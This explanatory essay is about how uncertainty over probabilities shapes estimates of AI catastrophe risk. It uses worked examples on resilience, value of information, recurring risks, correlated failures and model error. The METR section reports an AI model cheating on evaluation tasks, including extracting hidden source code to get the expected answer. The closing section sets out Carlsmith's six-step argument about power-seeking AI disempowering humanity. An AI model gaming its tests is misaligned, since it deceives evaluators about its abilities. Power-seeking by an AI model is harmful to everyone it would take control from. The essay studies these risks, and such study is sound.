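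The distribution over her later credences depends on what she will learn, so it may differ from the distribution over states of the world. Suppose she plans a month-long study that gives the right answer about the bottleneck 80% of the time. Her credence will fall from 6% to 3.9% if the study indicates that the bottleneck is real, and rise to 9.9% if it indicates the opposite. If she learns nothing, her credence will stay at 6%. Once the ten years are over, it will be 0% if there has been no catastrophe, or 100% if there has been one and she has survived. A distribution over later credences is therefore not very informative unless she gives a date and says what she expects to have learned by then.

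The rule also assumes that she will reason well. The philosopher Rachael Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, collects cases in which following the rule would be a mistake. If you know that you are about to take a drug that will make you 99% sure you can fly by flapping your arms, you shouldn't be 99% sure now. If you are eating spaghetti and expect to forget the meal, so that you will later give only a 10% chance that you ate it, you shouldn't lower your credence to 10% now. An agnostic who expects her professors to turn her into a believer doesn't therefore have evidence that God exists. A forecaster might expect a new job or new friends to raise her p(doom), without thinking that they would teach her anything about AI. Briggs concludes that you must follow Reflection only if you are certain that you will update by Bayes' rule on true evidence. If you are nearly certain, you should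 come close to following it.

### An objective chance

Reflection treats your later self as an expert. Philosophers have generalised it into what Spohn (2023) calls the expert principle, which roughly tells you to adopt the probabilities of any source that you regard as better informed than you. Lewis's Principal Principle gives chance this role. On this reading, the forecaster thinks that the world has some physical tendency towards catastrophe but doesn't know how strong it is. Her credence is then

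P(A) = Σᵢ xᵢ × P(ch(A) = xᵢ),

where the xᵢ are the possible values of the chance.

This comes closest to how people usually think about the bent coin. Kyburg gives the similar example of betting that the tenth roll of a possibly loaded die will be a two. Even here, your winnings depend on the tenth roll, not on the die's long-run behavior. The chances are a good guide to your bet only if that roll is an ordinary one, not one controlled by someone.

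For an AI catastrophe, there may be no such chance, since some theories of chance don't cover single cases. Even if there is one, its value may not be what the forecaster has in mind. If the world is deterministic, the chance on the usual view is already 0 or 1, and the forecaster's distribution puts 94% on 0 and 6% on 1. If the world isn't deterministic, the chance may shift with every decision a government or AI company makes, so she would have to say whether she means the chance today or on some later date. Nobody could check her answer, as with any chance of a one-off event.

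These readings agree for the bent coin because its bias is a fact about the coin, its chance of landing heads, and the credence you would settle on after enough flips. For an AI catastrophe, they can give the same person three different distributions. The reading in terms of unknown facts assumes the least, and even someone who thinks probability is only in the mind can accept it, so it is the most sensible way to understand a range such as 3–15% if the speaker hasn't explained it.

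### Resilience

The forecaster and her colleague both say 6%, but news about the bottleneck would move only the forecaster. The philosopher Brian Skyrms wrote about this property in 1977 under the name "resiliency". The EA Forum's *Credal resilience* entry defines a credence as more resilient the less you expect it to change in response to new evidence. A simple measure, close to the one Skyrms used, is

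resilience = 1 − max |P(A) − P(A | E)|,

where E can be any item on a list of things you might learn, not including the outcome itself. If the list contains only the truth about the bottleneck, the forecaster's resilience is 1 − 0.09 = 0.91 and her colleague's is 1. With the coins, the result of one flip moves your credence in heads on the next from 50% to 67% or 33% if the coin is bent, which gives a resilience of 0.83. For the fair coin it is 1.

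Gregory Lewis advises forecasters to report resilience along with their credence. Savage mentions an alternative in a footnote, which is to use a set of probability functions instead of one. With either approach, it matters whether resilience describes the evidence you will get or the evidence you could get. Pearl discusses an example from Spiegelhalter in which a patient comes to a specialist clinic where 10% of such patients have stomach cancer. The doctor wants to ask many questions before she acts on that figure. If the probability is still 10% afterwards, and no further question would change it much, she might reasonably go ahead with an endoscopy.

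Pearl then imagines a patient who refuses to answer any questions. The doctor's credence stays at 10%, but only because she can't learn anything more. She has no more reason to be confident in it than she would with a cooperative patient she hasn't yet questioned.

### Bid-ask spreads

The AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested expressing the resilience of a p(doom) as a bid-ask spread, the gap between the price at which you would buy a bet and the price at which you would sell it. He gives a 50% chance that a fair coin will land heads and a 50% chance that tomorrow's wind in his neighbourhood will blow more to the north than to the south, but he knows very little about the weather. If he had to offer bets on either side to anyone who wanted them, he might ask opponents to put up $1.05 for each dollar of his on the coin. That means buying a ticket that pays a dollar on heads for 49 cents and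 selling it for 51. For the wind, most people who accepted would have checked a forecast, so he would want them to put up $2 or more for each dollar of his. That means buying the equivalent ticket for 33 cents or less and selling it for 67 or more.

The forecaster has the same problem. Someone who knows the bottleneck is real will sell her a ticket on catastrophe for anything over 3 cents, and someone who knows it isn't will buy one from her for anything under 15 cents. If everyone who trades with her knows whether the bottleneck is real, she should pay no more than 3 cents and charge at least 15. If nobody knows, she can buy and sell at 6 cents. If half of them know, and the other half are equally likely to buy or sell, she breaks even on average by buying at 4.2 cents and selling at 9.

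The spread therefore depends on her own evidence and on what other people know. It also depends on both sides' wealth and risk aversion, which are unrelated to AI.

You could instead report the variance you expect in your credence over time. This requires no traders, but it depends on what you will get to learn. Ngo may never learn enough meteorology to move his credence about the wind from 50%, but that credence is still more fragile than his credence about the coin, because he could easily look up a forecast. Variance also leaves out direction. A standard deviation of 5.2 points doesn't show that the forecaster's credence could rise much further than it could fall, as her prices of 3 and 15 cents do.

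She can avoid both problems by describing how a particular investigation might change her credence. For example, she can say that her credence is 6%, and that after a month studying the bottleneck there is a 65% chance it would be about 4% and a 35% chance it would be about 10%. People can then see how firm her estimate is, even if she never does the study and nobody offers her a bet.

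## When does the spread change a forecast or a decision?

### One bet on one event

Suppose an AI system might cause an accident this year that would cost its developer $100 million. An engineer at the company puts the risk at 3% if the system's monitoring works and 15% if it doesn't. She is 75% confident that the monitoring works, so her overall probability of an accident is 6%. For $4 million, the company can buy a safeguard that would certainly prevent the accident.

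Without the safeguard, the company's expected loss is 0.75 × $3 million + 0.25 × $15 million = $6 million, so it should buy. A colleague who is sure that the risk is exactly 6% would calculate the same expected loss and give the same advice, so the engineer's range of 3–15% doesn't change the decision.

This is true of any single bet on a single event. If θ is the unknown probability, W is what you get if the event happens and L is what you get if it doesn't, then

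E[θW + (1 − θ)L] = E[θ] × W + (1 − E[θ]) × L,

where E stands for an average over your distribution for θ. The right-hand side contains only the average of θ, because expected value is linear in the probability. Ordinary risk aversion doesn't change this, since W and L can be utilities instead of dollars, although some people also dislike unknown odds for their own sake.

The average here is the mean, not the median that people sometimes suggest, as Howard (1988) points out in *Uncertainty about Probability*. The engineer's median is 3%, because she puts three quarters of her weight on that value. With that figure, the company would expect to lose only $3 million and would wrongly turn down the safeguard.

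### Learning before you act

Now suppose the company can test the monitoring before it decides. If the monitoring works, the expected loss is $3 million and the safeguard isn't worth buying. If it doesn't work, the company pays $4 million for the safeguard. The test lowers the expected cost from $4 million to 0.75 × $3 million + 0.25 × $4 million = $3.25 million, so the company should be willing to pay up to $750,000 for it.

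Decision analysts call this the value of information. Vaniver, a pseudonymous LessWrong writer, defines it as how much answering a question lets someone improve a decision. The test is worth nothing to the colleague who is sure of 6%, because no result would change his advice.

The spread matters here only if new information could move the estimate past the point where the decision changes, which is 4% for a $4 million safeguard. If the safeguard cost $2 million, the company should buy it whether the risk is 3% or 15%, so the test would waste money despite the wide range.

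Howard also shows that knowing whether an event will happen is always worth at least as much as knowing its probability. If the company could find out whether the accident was coming, it would buy the safeguard only 6% of the time, at an expected cost of $240,000. That knowledge would be worth $3.76 million, about five times as much as the test.

Sometimes you can learn only by taking the gamble, as in David Chapman's puzzle in *Probability, knowledge, and meta-probability* (2013). Each box in the puzzle takes a $1 coin and returns either $2 or nothing. A brown box pays out 45% of the time. Of two identical-looking green boxes, one pays out 90% of the time and the other never does. You pull a box out of a sack at random and receive 100 coins. You can keep any coins you don't gamble, plus whatever the box pays out.

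Whichever colour you drew, your first coin has a 45% chance of paying out, so it returns 90 cents on average. With the brown box, the same is true of every later coin, so you are better off keeping your $100. If you had to commit all 100 coins in advance, you would expect to finish with $90 from a green box too.

But you can stop whenever you like. If your first coin in a green box pays out, you know that you have the good one. You then play the other 99 coins and expect to finish with $2 + 99 × $1.80 = $180.20. If it doesn't pay out, the probability that you have the good box falls from 1/2 to 1/11. It is still worth playing a second coin, because a win would be worth about $79 more to you than keeping your remaining coins. The best plan is to give up after two losses:

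| What happens | Probability | Expected final amount | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coin pays out | 45% | $180.20 | $81.09 |
| First coin loses, second pays out | 4.5% | $178.40 | $8.03 |
| Both coins lose | 50.5% | $98.00 | $49.49 |
| Total | 100% | | $138.61 |

You would average $135.54 by giving up after one loss and $138.46 by giving up after three. After two losses, the probability that you have the good box is 1/101, which is too low to justify spending another dollar.

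If someone told you at the start which green box you had, you could expect 0.5 × $180 + 0.5 × $100 = $140, so two coins are enough to get nearly all the benefit of knowing. Chapman also describes a blue box whose payout rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 90%, so its first coin also has a 45% chance of paying out. If you knew the blue box's rate, you would play only when it was above 50% and could expect about $118. Knowing the payout rate is worth $40 with a green box, about $18 with the blue box and nothing with the brown one.

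Jeremy Salwen, commenting on the post, objected that the puzzle shows the mistake of ignoring what happens later, not a weakness in single probabilities. He compared it to someone who earns $100 a day at a store so disorganised that any working day has a 1/5 chance of being payday. Each day she works out that her expected pay that day is $20, so she stays at home. Giving her a distribution over the 1/5 wouldn't help, because her mistake is leaving out the pay she would receive later for that day's work.

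Salwen also considered a green box with only two coins to play. Playing the first coin, and the second only if the first pays out, gives an expected $2.26, against $2 for keeping both. Ordinary expected-value calculations are enough to find this plan. Chapman agreed, and replied that he meant only that two situations with the same probability can call for different decisions. Like the fair coin and the bent one, such situations differ in the probabilities of sequences of outcomes.

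It also matters that a losing coin costs only a dollar. In *Probability and radical uncertainty* (2013), Chapman then considers a sealed box whose workings you don't know. One reader suggested handing Chapman a coin, asking him to put it in for you, and treating a refusal as evidence that the box harms people who use it. Anyone who wants to learn about the risk of an AI catastrophe similarly has to rely mostly on indirect evidence of this kind, because one bad trial could be the last.

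### Risks that recur every year

Suppose there is a 1% chance of some disaster next year. If you know that the risk is exactly 1% every year, the probability of getting through a century without the disaster is 0.99^100 = 36.6%. If you are unsure of the annual risk and your distribution for it is Beta(1, 99), your probability for next year is still 1%. But each quiet year lowers your estimate a little, so the probability of a quiet century is

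99/100 × 100/101 × … × 198/199 = 99/199 = 49.7%.

A simpler distribution shows why the spread raises the chance of survival. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 0% every year or 2% every year, so it still averages 1%. The chance of surviving the century is 100% in the first case and 0.98^100 = 13.3% in the second, which averages 56.6%. At a constant 1% a year, it would be 36.6%. Doubling the risk from 1% to 2% lowers the chance of survival by 23 percentage points, but removing the risk raises it by 63.

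For two years, the probability of no disaster is (1 − m)² + v, where m is the mean of your distribution for the annual risk θ and v is its variance. The probability of a disaster in both years is m² + v, so the spread makes both extremes more likely. For longer periods, the mean and variance aren't enough to calculate these probabilities. Howard shows that the probability of a given number of events in n exchangeable trials depends on the first n moments of the distribution, which are the averages of θ, θ² and so on up to θⁿ.

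David Johnston made this argument on the EA Forum in response to an article on nuclear war. The article had turned expert estimates of around 1% for the next year into a probability of over 50% for the next century by treating the annual risk as known and constant. Johnston compared that method with a model that starts from the same annual risk but lowers it with each peaceful year. With a deliberately high starting risk of 5%, the constant-risk model gives a 0.6% chance of avoiding nuclear war for 100 years, while the updating model gives 17%. With inputs he considered more realistic, the probability of nuclear war within the century was 76% on the constant-risk model and 57% on the updating model.

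The same mistake can occur when you convert a probability for the century into an annual one. If someone whose distribution for the annual risk is Beta(1, 99) puts the probability of a disaster this century at 50.3%, and you assume a constant risk, you will calculate an annual risk of about 0.7%, but her probability for next year is 1%.

If the annual risk is known to be 1%, the median wait for the first disaster is 69 years and the mean is 100 years. Under Beta(1, 99), the median is 99 years and the mean is infinite, because the distribution puts enough weight on risks very close to zero. It would be unwise to take these long-run results literally. As a commenter on Johnston's post pointed out, the underlying risk won't stay the same over such a long time, so the years are no longer exchangeable.

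Extrapolating annual risks has a more basic problem when applied to AI, because much of the risk may come from a single transition, the step to systems more capable than people. Another comment distinguished such step risks from state risks, which last as long as the world stays in a vulnerable state. The risk of nuclear war is mostly a state risk, since it continues for as long as countries keep the weapons.

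Suppose someone thinks this step has a 10% chance of happening next year and a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe whenever it happens. Her probability of catastrophe next year is then 1%. Treating that as a constant annual risk would give 63% over a century, but her estimate should not exceed 10% over any period. Allowing for uncertainty about the annual rate wouldn't fix this, because the risk has no stable annual rate. Annual risks would matter more if dangerous systems remained in use for decades and each could still cause a catastrophe.

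### What repeated runs of AI agents show

Researchers have measured repeated exposure in AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer largely by themselves. METR, an organisation that evaluates these agents, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a person. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that METR's results fitted a simple model in which an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. Under this model, an agent that succeeds at half of one-hour tasks should succeed at a quarter of two-hour tasks.

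Ord added in a footnote that some tasks may be harder per minute than others. Averaging over them would make success fall more slowly with task length than a single failure rate implies, just as averaging over annual risks makes a century without disaster more likely. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are hard, with success halving every 30 minutes, and half are easy, with success halving every four hours. The agent succeeds at 55% of one-hour tasks. If you assumed a single failure rate based on that figure, you would predict 9% success on four-hour tasks, but the true figure is 25%.

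In 2026, Ord changed his mind and concluded that an agent's failure rate declines as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the success curve can't establish this, because a mixture of tasks with different constant failure rates can produce the same curve. Repeated runs of an agent on the same task help distinguish these possibilities. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that in 83% of sets of repeated runs in METR's data, the agent either always succeeds or always fails. If the runs were independent, this would be true of about 60% of sets.

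In Zhao's own analysis of repeated runs, no model showed a clear sign of a declining failure rate. That result depends on assumptions the data can't confirm, including that no hidden cause links different runs of the same task. As with the bent coin, information about the spread comes from agreement between trials.

That spread affects how much you gain by trying again. In the example with easy and hard tasks, the agent succeeds at 55% of one-hour tasks. If every task were equally hard, it would succeed at least once in two attempts 79% of the time. With the mixture, it does so 71% of the time, because a task the agent fails once is more likely to be a hard one.

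### Failures with a shared cause

Suppose a company runs ten AI systems, each with a 10% chance of failing this year. If the failures are independent, the probability that at least one fails is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, and the probability that all ten fail is one in ten billion. Now suppose instead that the systems can fail only because of a shared flaw, which has a 10% chance of existing and would make all ten fail. Each system still has a 10% chance of failing, but the probability that at least one fails is now 10%, and so is the probability that all ten fail.

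Between these extremes, the systems might share a failure rate that nobody knows. The middle column of the table uses Beta(1, 9), which has a mean of 10%.

| | Independent failures | Unknown common rate | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| At least one system fails | 65% | 53% | 10% |
| All ten systems fail | 1 in 10 billion | About 1 in 92,000 | 10% |
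| Second system fails, if the first has | 10% | 18% | 100% |

If the company cares only about the average number of failures, the shared flaw doesn't matter. If a single failure is enough to cause a disaster, the shared flaw makes disaster less likely. But if the systems back each other up, so that disaster happens only when all ten fail, the shared flaw removes nearly all of the protection. Ten copies of one AI model are likely to be closer to the shared-flaw case than to independence, because they have the same weaknesses.

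The last row resembles Howard's example of nuclear power plants. He calculates that if one plant in a group with a low probability of failure fails, the probability that a second will fail can rise considerably.

### The general rule

*Uncertainty about Probability* (Mosleh and Bier, 1996) gives the general condition behind these examples: uncertainty about a probability can affect a decision whenever the expected value of the outcome you care about is nonlinear in that probability. You can check this by plotting the payoff or forecast you would have if you knew the probability was θ, for each value of θ. If the graph is a straight line, you can replace your distribution with its mean. If it curves upwards, as it does for the chance of a quiet century, the spread makes the answer higher than the mean alone would give, and if it curves downwards, as it does for the chance that at least one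 of ten systems fails, the spread makes it lower.

The same rule applies when you can learn the risk before you act. If the company will know the risk of an accident, θ, before it decides, its expected cost is the smaller of $100 million × θ and $4 million. This cost rises in a straight line until θ reaches 4%, then stays flat. If the distribution lies entirely on one side of 4%, the information is worth nothing, however wide the distribution is. The engineer's 3% and 15% fall on opposite sides, so learning the risk could change the company's decision.

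These calculations assume that the spread comes from uncertainty about facts, such as whether the monitoring works. Mosleh and Bier distinguish this uncertainty from the imprecision of someone who can't settle on a number, which doesn't appear to fit the usual axioms of personal probability. If the engineer said 3–15% only because she couldn't decide between those figures, she would have no weights for averaging them, and the company couldn't work out what the test was worth.

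## How does the chance that the model is wrong enter the estimate?

The engineer's 6% risk of an accident depends on her assumptions about the monitoring. If she has overlooked some other way for the system to fail, her answer can be badly wrong even if her arithmetic is correct. Every calculated probability or interval is conditional on a model in this way.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for bringing this doubt into the number. Let X be a catastrophe and A the statement that the argument about its probability is sound. If X happens, it happens either with A true or with A false, so P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A). Writing each term as a conditional probability gives

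P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

A safety report supplies only P(X | A). Suppose it calculates a risk of one in a million, and you think there is a 1% chance that its argument is flawed and a 1% risk of catastrophe if it is. Your probability of catastrophe should then be

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001,

or about one in ten thousand. That is a hundred times the report's figure, and 99% of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

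The correction raises very low estimates and lowers very high ones because almost any value of P(X | not A) is less extreme than they are. If Yampolskiy's 99.99% came directly from an argument with a 5% chance of being flawed, and humanity had an even chance of surviving if the argument was flawed, the corrected estimate would be about 97.5%.

A small chance that the model is wrong hardly changes an estimate that isn't close to 0% or 100%. If a model gives 10% and has a 1% chance of being wrong, the corrected figure must lie between 9.9% and 10.9%. But few people would trust a model of AI catastrophe that much. If the chance of being wrong is 30%, the 10% becomes 7.6% if you put the risk in that case at 2%, and 19% if you put it at 40%.

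In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the chance that a first assessment is wrong part of his general account of existential risk. He writes that this factor "often dominates in low-probability, high-consequence risks", especially those involving new technology or complex social dynamics. Most published estimates of AI risk are not low, so error matters for them mainly because the arguments behind them are so uncertain.

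### How often arguments fail

Ord and his co-authors used the rate at which journals retract papers as evidence about P(not A). One study of biomedical journals estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many serious errors never lead to a retraction, so the rate of flawed arguments is probably higher.

They also divided soundness into three parts:

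P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C),

where T means that the background theory is adequate, M that the model built from it is adequate, and C that the calculations are correct. History has examples of each going wrong. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactive decay also heats it. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the relevant physics but left lithium-7 out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. The arithmetic in most estimates of AI risk is simple, so the doubt falls mainly on theory and model.

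### The particle colliders

The main test case in *Probing the Improbable* is the fear that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. One worry about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in the United States was that it could produce a clump of "strange matter" that would convert everything it touched into more strange matter. Physicists replied that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all over the universe, and stars have survived them. An influential version of this argument put the risk below two in a billion per year.

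That argument has about 30 steps. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake is 0.3%, which is far larger than the risk the argument reports. In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Bostrom found a serious flaw. Earlier work had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but observers only exist on planets that survive, so nobody could have observed anything else. Correcting the flaw lowered the estimate to below one in a trillion per year, so a flaw in a safety argument doesn't imply that the machine is dangerous.

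A 2008 safety study gave three arguments against the worry that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) in Geneva could produce dangerous black holes. First, microscopic black holes should evaporate at once. Second, if they didn't, they would probably keep their electric charge, so the Earth would already have trapped the ones that cosmic rays make, and survived. Third, if that was also wrong, any black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. There is danger only if all three arguments fail. If each had a 1% chance of failing and they were independent, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. But they share some physics, so they might fail together.

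Ord and colleagues then asked how small the risk would have to be if the safety case were flawed. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and 6.5 billion people are alive, the probability of destroying the Earth must stay below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the chance of a flaw in the safety case is 1 in 10,000, the risk given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume a figure that low without further argument.

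The LHC has since run without destroying the Earth. This is very weak evidence about whether 0.15% was reasonable, because nearly everyone expected that outcome, including people who thought the risk was too high to accept.

### Inside and outside an argument

Scott Alexander (2010), in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, imagines an election model that gives the incumbent a better than 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. This is the confidence level inside the argument. Your confidence that the incumbent will win, which is the level outside the argument, should be much lower, because political scientists write confused models, and staff publish results with the candidates' names swapped, far more often than one time in a billion.

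Alexander argues that if the model is broken, you should go back towards 50%, because you would have given the incumbent about 50% without the model, and only the model gave you a reason to go higher. With a 1% chance that it is broken, your credence in a win should be about 99.5%. This is his answer to the objection that a broken model is as likely to be too low as too high.

In a lottery with a billion players, by contrast, your probability that Bob wins is one in a billion, and doubts about your understanding of lotteries barely change it. The draw may be rigged, but you have no more reason to think it is rigged for Bob than for anyone else.

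These examples suggest setting P(X | not A) to p, the credence you would have had without the argument. An argument that you consider 99% likely to be sound can't take you below 0.01 × p, so it can lower your probability by a factor of at most 100. Some people in online discussions estimated the risk from the LHC at around 1 in 10²⁵. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the 2008 safety study, mentioned a figure below 1 in 10⁴⁰ in a talk, although physicists never published one. Such numbers can only be estimates of P(X | A), the probability if the argument is sound.

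But the starting credence can itself be tiny. A commenter under Alexander's post pointed out that the speculative physics that predicts microscopic black holes also predicts that they evaporate. If that physics is wrong, there is little reason to expect the black holes at all. On this view, the risk given a flaw could be far below 0.15%, and the formula overstated the LHC's risk. People disagree much more about the starting credence for an AI catastrophe. If an argument for doom fails, someone who thinks of AI as another industrial technology will fall back on a lower number than someone who thinks of it as a new and more capable species.

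Forecasters sometimes make this correction to their own work. In the week of the 2020 US presidential election, a statistical model gave Joe Biden a 96% chance of winning. *So what's with that claim that Biden has a 96% chance* (2020), a post on a statistics blog, lists the modellers' reasons for doubting this figure. Their past forecasts of votes in individual states had been poorly calibrated, and other forecasters and the betting markets gave Biden lower odds, but the model included neither fact.

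### Is the correction only a guess?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to this procedure in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They accept that forecasters should allow for their models being wrong. But a model can't be used to estimate the probability that it is wrong, or the risk if it is, so they conclude that forecasters who make this allowance are guessing.

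Their premise is correct, and Ord and his co-authors also say in a footnote that no argument can fully allow for its own flaws, because that would take a further argument at a higher level. The issue is how much the guess can vary. The table applies the formula to a calculated risk of one in a million.

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Risk if flawed: 0.1% | Risk if flawed: 1% | Risk if flawed: 10% |
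|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |

The largest answer is 5,000 times the smallest, so Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the formula doesn't produce a reliable number. But every answer is at least double the original one in a million, which is useful to know. Anyone who wants to act on the original figure has to argue that the chance of a flaw, multiplied by the risk given a flaw, is well below one in a million.

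The correction constrains the probability less when the original estimate is moderate and the argument is weak. If you don't estimate the risk in the case where the argument is flawed, you know only that P(X) lies between P(X | A) × P(A) and that figure plus P(not A). For a model of AI catastrophe that gives 10% and has an even chance of being wrong, the range is 5% to 55%. The final estimate then depends mostly on how likely you think catastrophe is if the model is wrong.

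This is a good reason to show the judgement separately, but not to omit it, which would amount to setting the chance of a flaw at zero. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on public risk assessment, adds that risk managers commonly work with imprecise and contested probabilities taken from experts' qualitative assessments. They have no alternative when doing nothing is also a choice.

The formula can also account for doubt about the formula itself. Suppose there is a 90% chance that Ord and his co-authors are wrong and that you should take a report's estimate of one in a billion at face value. If their method would have given one in a million, your probability should be 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in ten million. Even with that much doubt about their method, your estimate is about a hundred times the report's.

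### METR's time horizons

Measurements of AI systems also depend on models, and the dependence is easier to see there. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that an AI agent completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. In June, METR (2026) published an attempt to measure it for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR therefore had to decide how to score the attempts in which it cheated.

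| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, 11.3 hours is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. Both of the other estimates lie outside the 5–40 hour interval. That interval accounts for luck in which tasks and attempts METR used, but not for uncertainty about the scoring rule.

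Ord's formula also works for intervals. Suppose you read 5–40 hours as a 95% credible interval for the horizon, and you are 80% confident that the usual rule is appropriate. If the rule isn't appropriate, you think there is a 50% chance that the horizon lies in that range. Your probability for the range is then 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50% = 86%.

The rows differ partly in what they measure. Someone who wants to know how well the model solves problems within the rules has good reason to count cheating as failure. But a model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly, and it gets no credit for that under the usual rule.

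METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It still judged that the AI model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, because of its scores on other benchmarks and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor call this kind of judgement from outside the estimation model a guess, but METR had evidence for it. The evidence wasn't fully independent, since OpenAI had supplied the benchmark scores.

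Three months earlier, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) had tested less obvious choices. To find a time horizon, METR fits a curve to an agent's results on about 230 tasks:

probability of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. To get an interval, METR repeatedly resamples the tasks and attempts and fits the same kind of curve each time. The interval therefore leaves out doubt about the curve itself.

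Better results can lower the estimated time horizon. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, but it fell to 9 hours when METR changed all the model's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into successes. A few failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve flatter, and a flatter curve falls to a 50% chance of success at a longer task length. Using only the tasks METR has kept private lowered the original estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes. Allowing for errors in the estimated task lengths lowered it by perhaps 25–40%, though METR was very unsure of that figure.

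Most of the alternative curves METR tried gave recent models shorter horizons, but these were still inside the published intervals, which were already wide. Those intervals therefore covered the effect of changing the curve much better than the interval for GPT-5.6 Sol covered the effect of changing the scoring rule. Nobody could have known this from the width of the intervals alone. In January 2026, one of the main authors on METR's original time-horizon paper, writing for METR, complained that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

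### Averaging over models

If you have several plausible models, you can also combine them. In Bayesian model averaging, the probability of an event X given data D is

P(X | D) = Σₖ P(X | Mₖ, D) × P(Mₖ | D),

where M₁, M₂ and so on are the candidate models. Each model's weight is its probability after you have seen the data.

Suppose an AI system makes a serious error on 1% of jobs according to one model and 10% according to another, and you consider the two models equally likely. The system then completes 20 jobs without an error. The probability of this is 0.99²⁰ = 82% under the first model and 0.9²⁰ = 12% under the second. By Bayes' rule, the models' weights become 87% and 13%, so your probability of an error on the next job is 0.87 × 1% + 0.13 × 10% = 2.2%.

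Averaging the models is better than picking the 1% model and ignoring your doubts about it. But the weights on the listed models always add up to 100%, so a model that isn't on the list gets none. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (2017) distinguishes M-closed problems, in which the true model is on the list, from M-open problems, in which you know it isn't and can't write it down. Averaging is the correct method only for M-closed problems, and then only if the starting weights are right.

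In an M-open problem, more data can make the estimate worse. Suppose the system's true error rate is 3%, and you see 30 errors in 1,000 jobs. Both the 1% model and the 10% model fit this badly, but the 10% model fits worse, so the odds in favour of the 1% model rise to about 14 billion to one. The average then gives an error rate of 1%, a third of the rate you observed. *Holes in Bayesian Statistics* (2020) describes the general problem that, as data accumulate, model averaging ends up selecting a single model, which is inappropriate when none of them is correct.

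Averaging can still help when every model is wrong. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) quotes the view that it often predicts better than any single model chosen from the list. But the results need checking, because averaging without validation can produce the overconfidence it was meant to prevent, as the systematic review *Bayesian model averaging* (2015) warns. In the example, a check would reveal the problem immediately, because under the 1% model the chance of 30 or more errors in 1,000 jobs is less than one in a million.

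An analyst can add "none of these models" to the list, but has to set its weight by judgement, as with P(not A) in Ord's formula. Bayes' rule can't supply the weight because it requires the probability of the data under each option, and "none of these" doesn't specify one. For AI catastrophe, there is also no record of past cases that could show that the listed models fit badly.

The forecaster who gave a 6% probability of catastrophe considered only whether a bottleneck in AI research exists and what the risk would be with and without one. She might give a 20% weight to the possibility that this is the wrong way to think about the problem. Her overall probability would then be 5.2% if she puts the risk in that case at 2%, and 8.8% if she puts it at 20%. If she reports both the weight and the risk she assumed, readers who disagree can substitute their own figures.

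## What happens when uncertain estimates are multiplied or averaged?

People often estimate the risk from AI by dividing the path to a catastrophe into steps, giving each step a probability and multiplying the probabilities. If they are unsure of those probabilities, the result depends on whether their doubts about different steps are related and on which kind of average they take at the end. Together, these can change an estimate by a factor of ten.

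### Six steps to a catastrophe

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the probability that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or hacking. These systems also make plans, and they understand what they could gain from having power over people. His argument has six steps:

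1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
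6. That loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have happened. Multiplying the six gives about 5%. Carlsmith also tried low and high values for the steps, which gave totals from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022, he raised his total to over 10%, without giving new figures for the steps.

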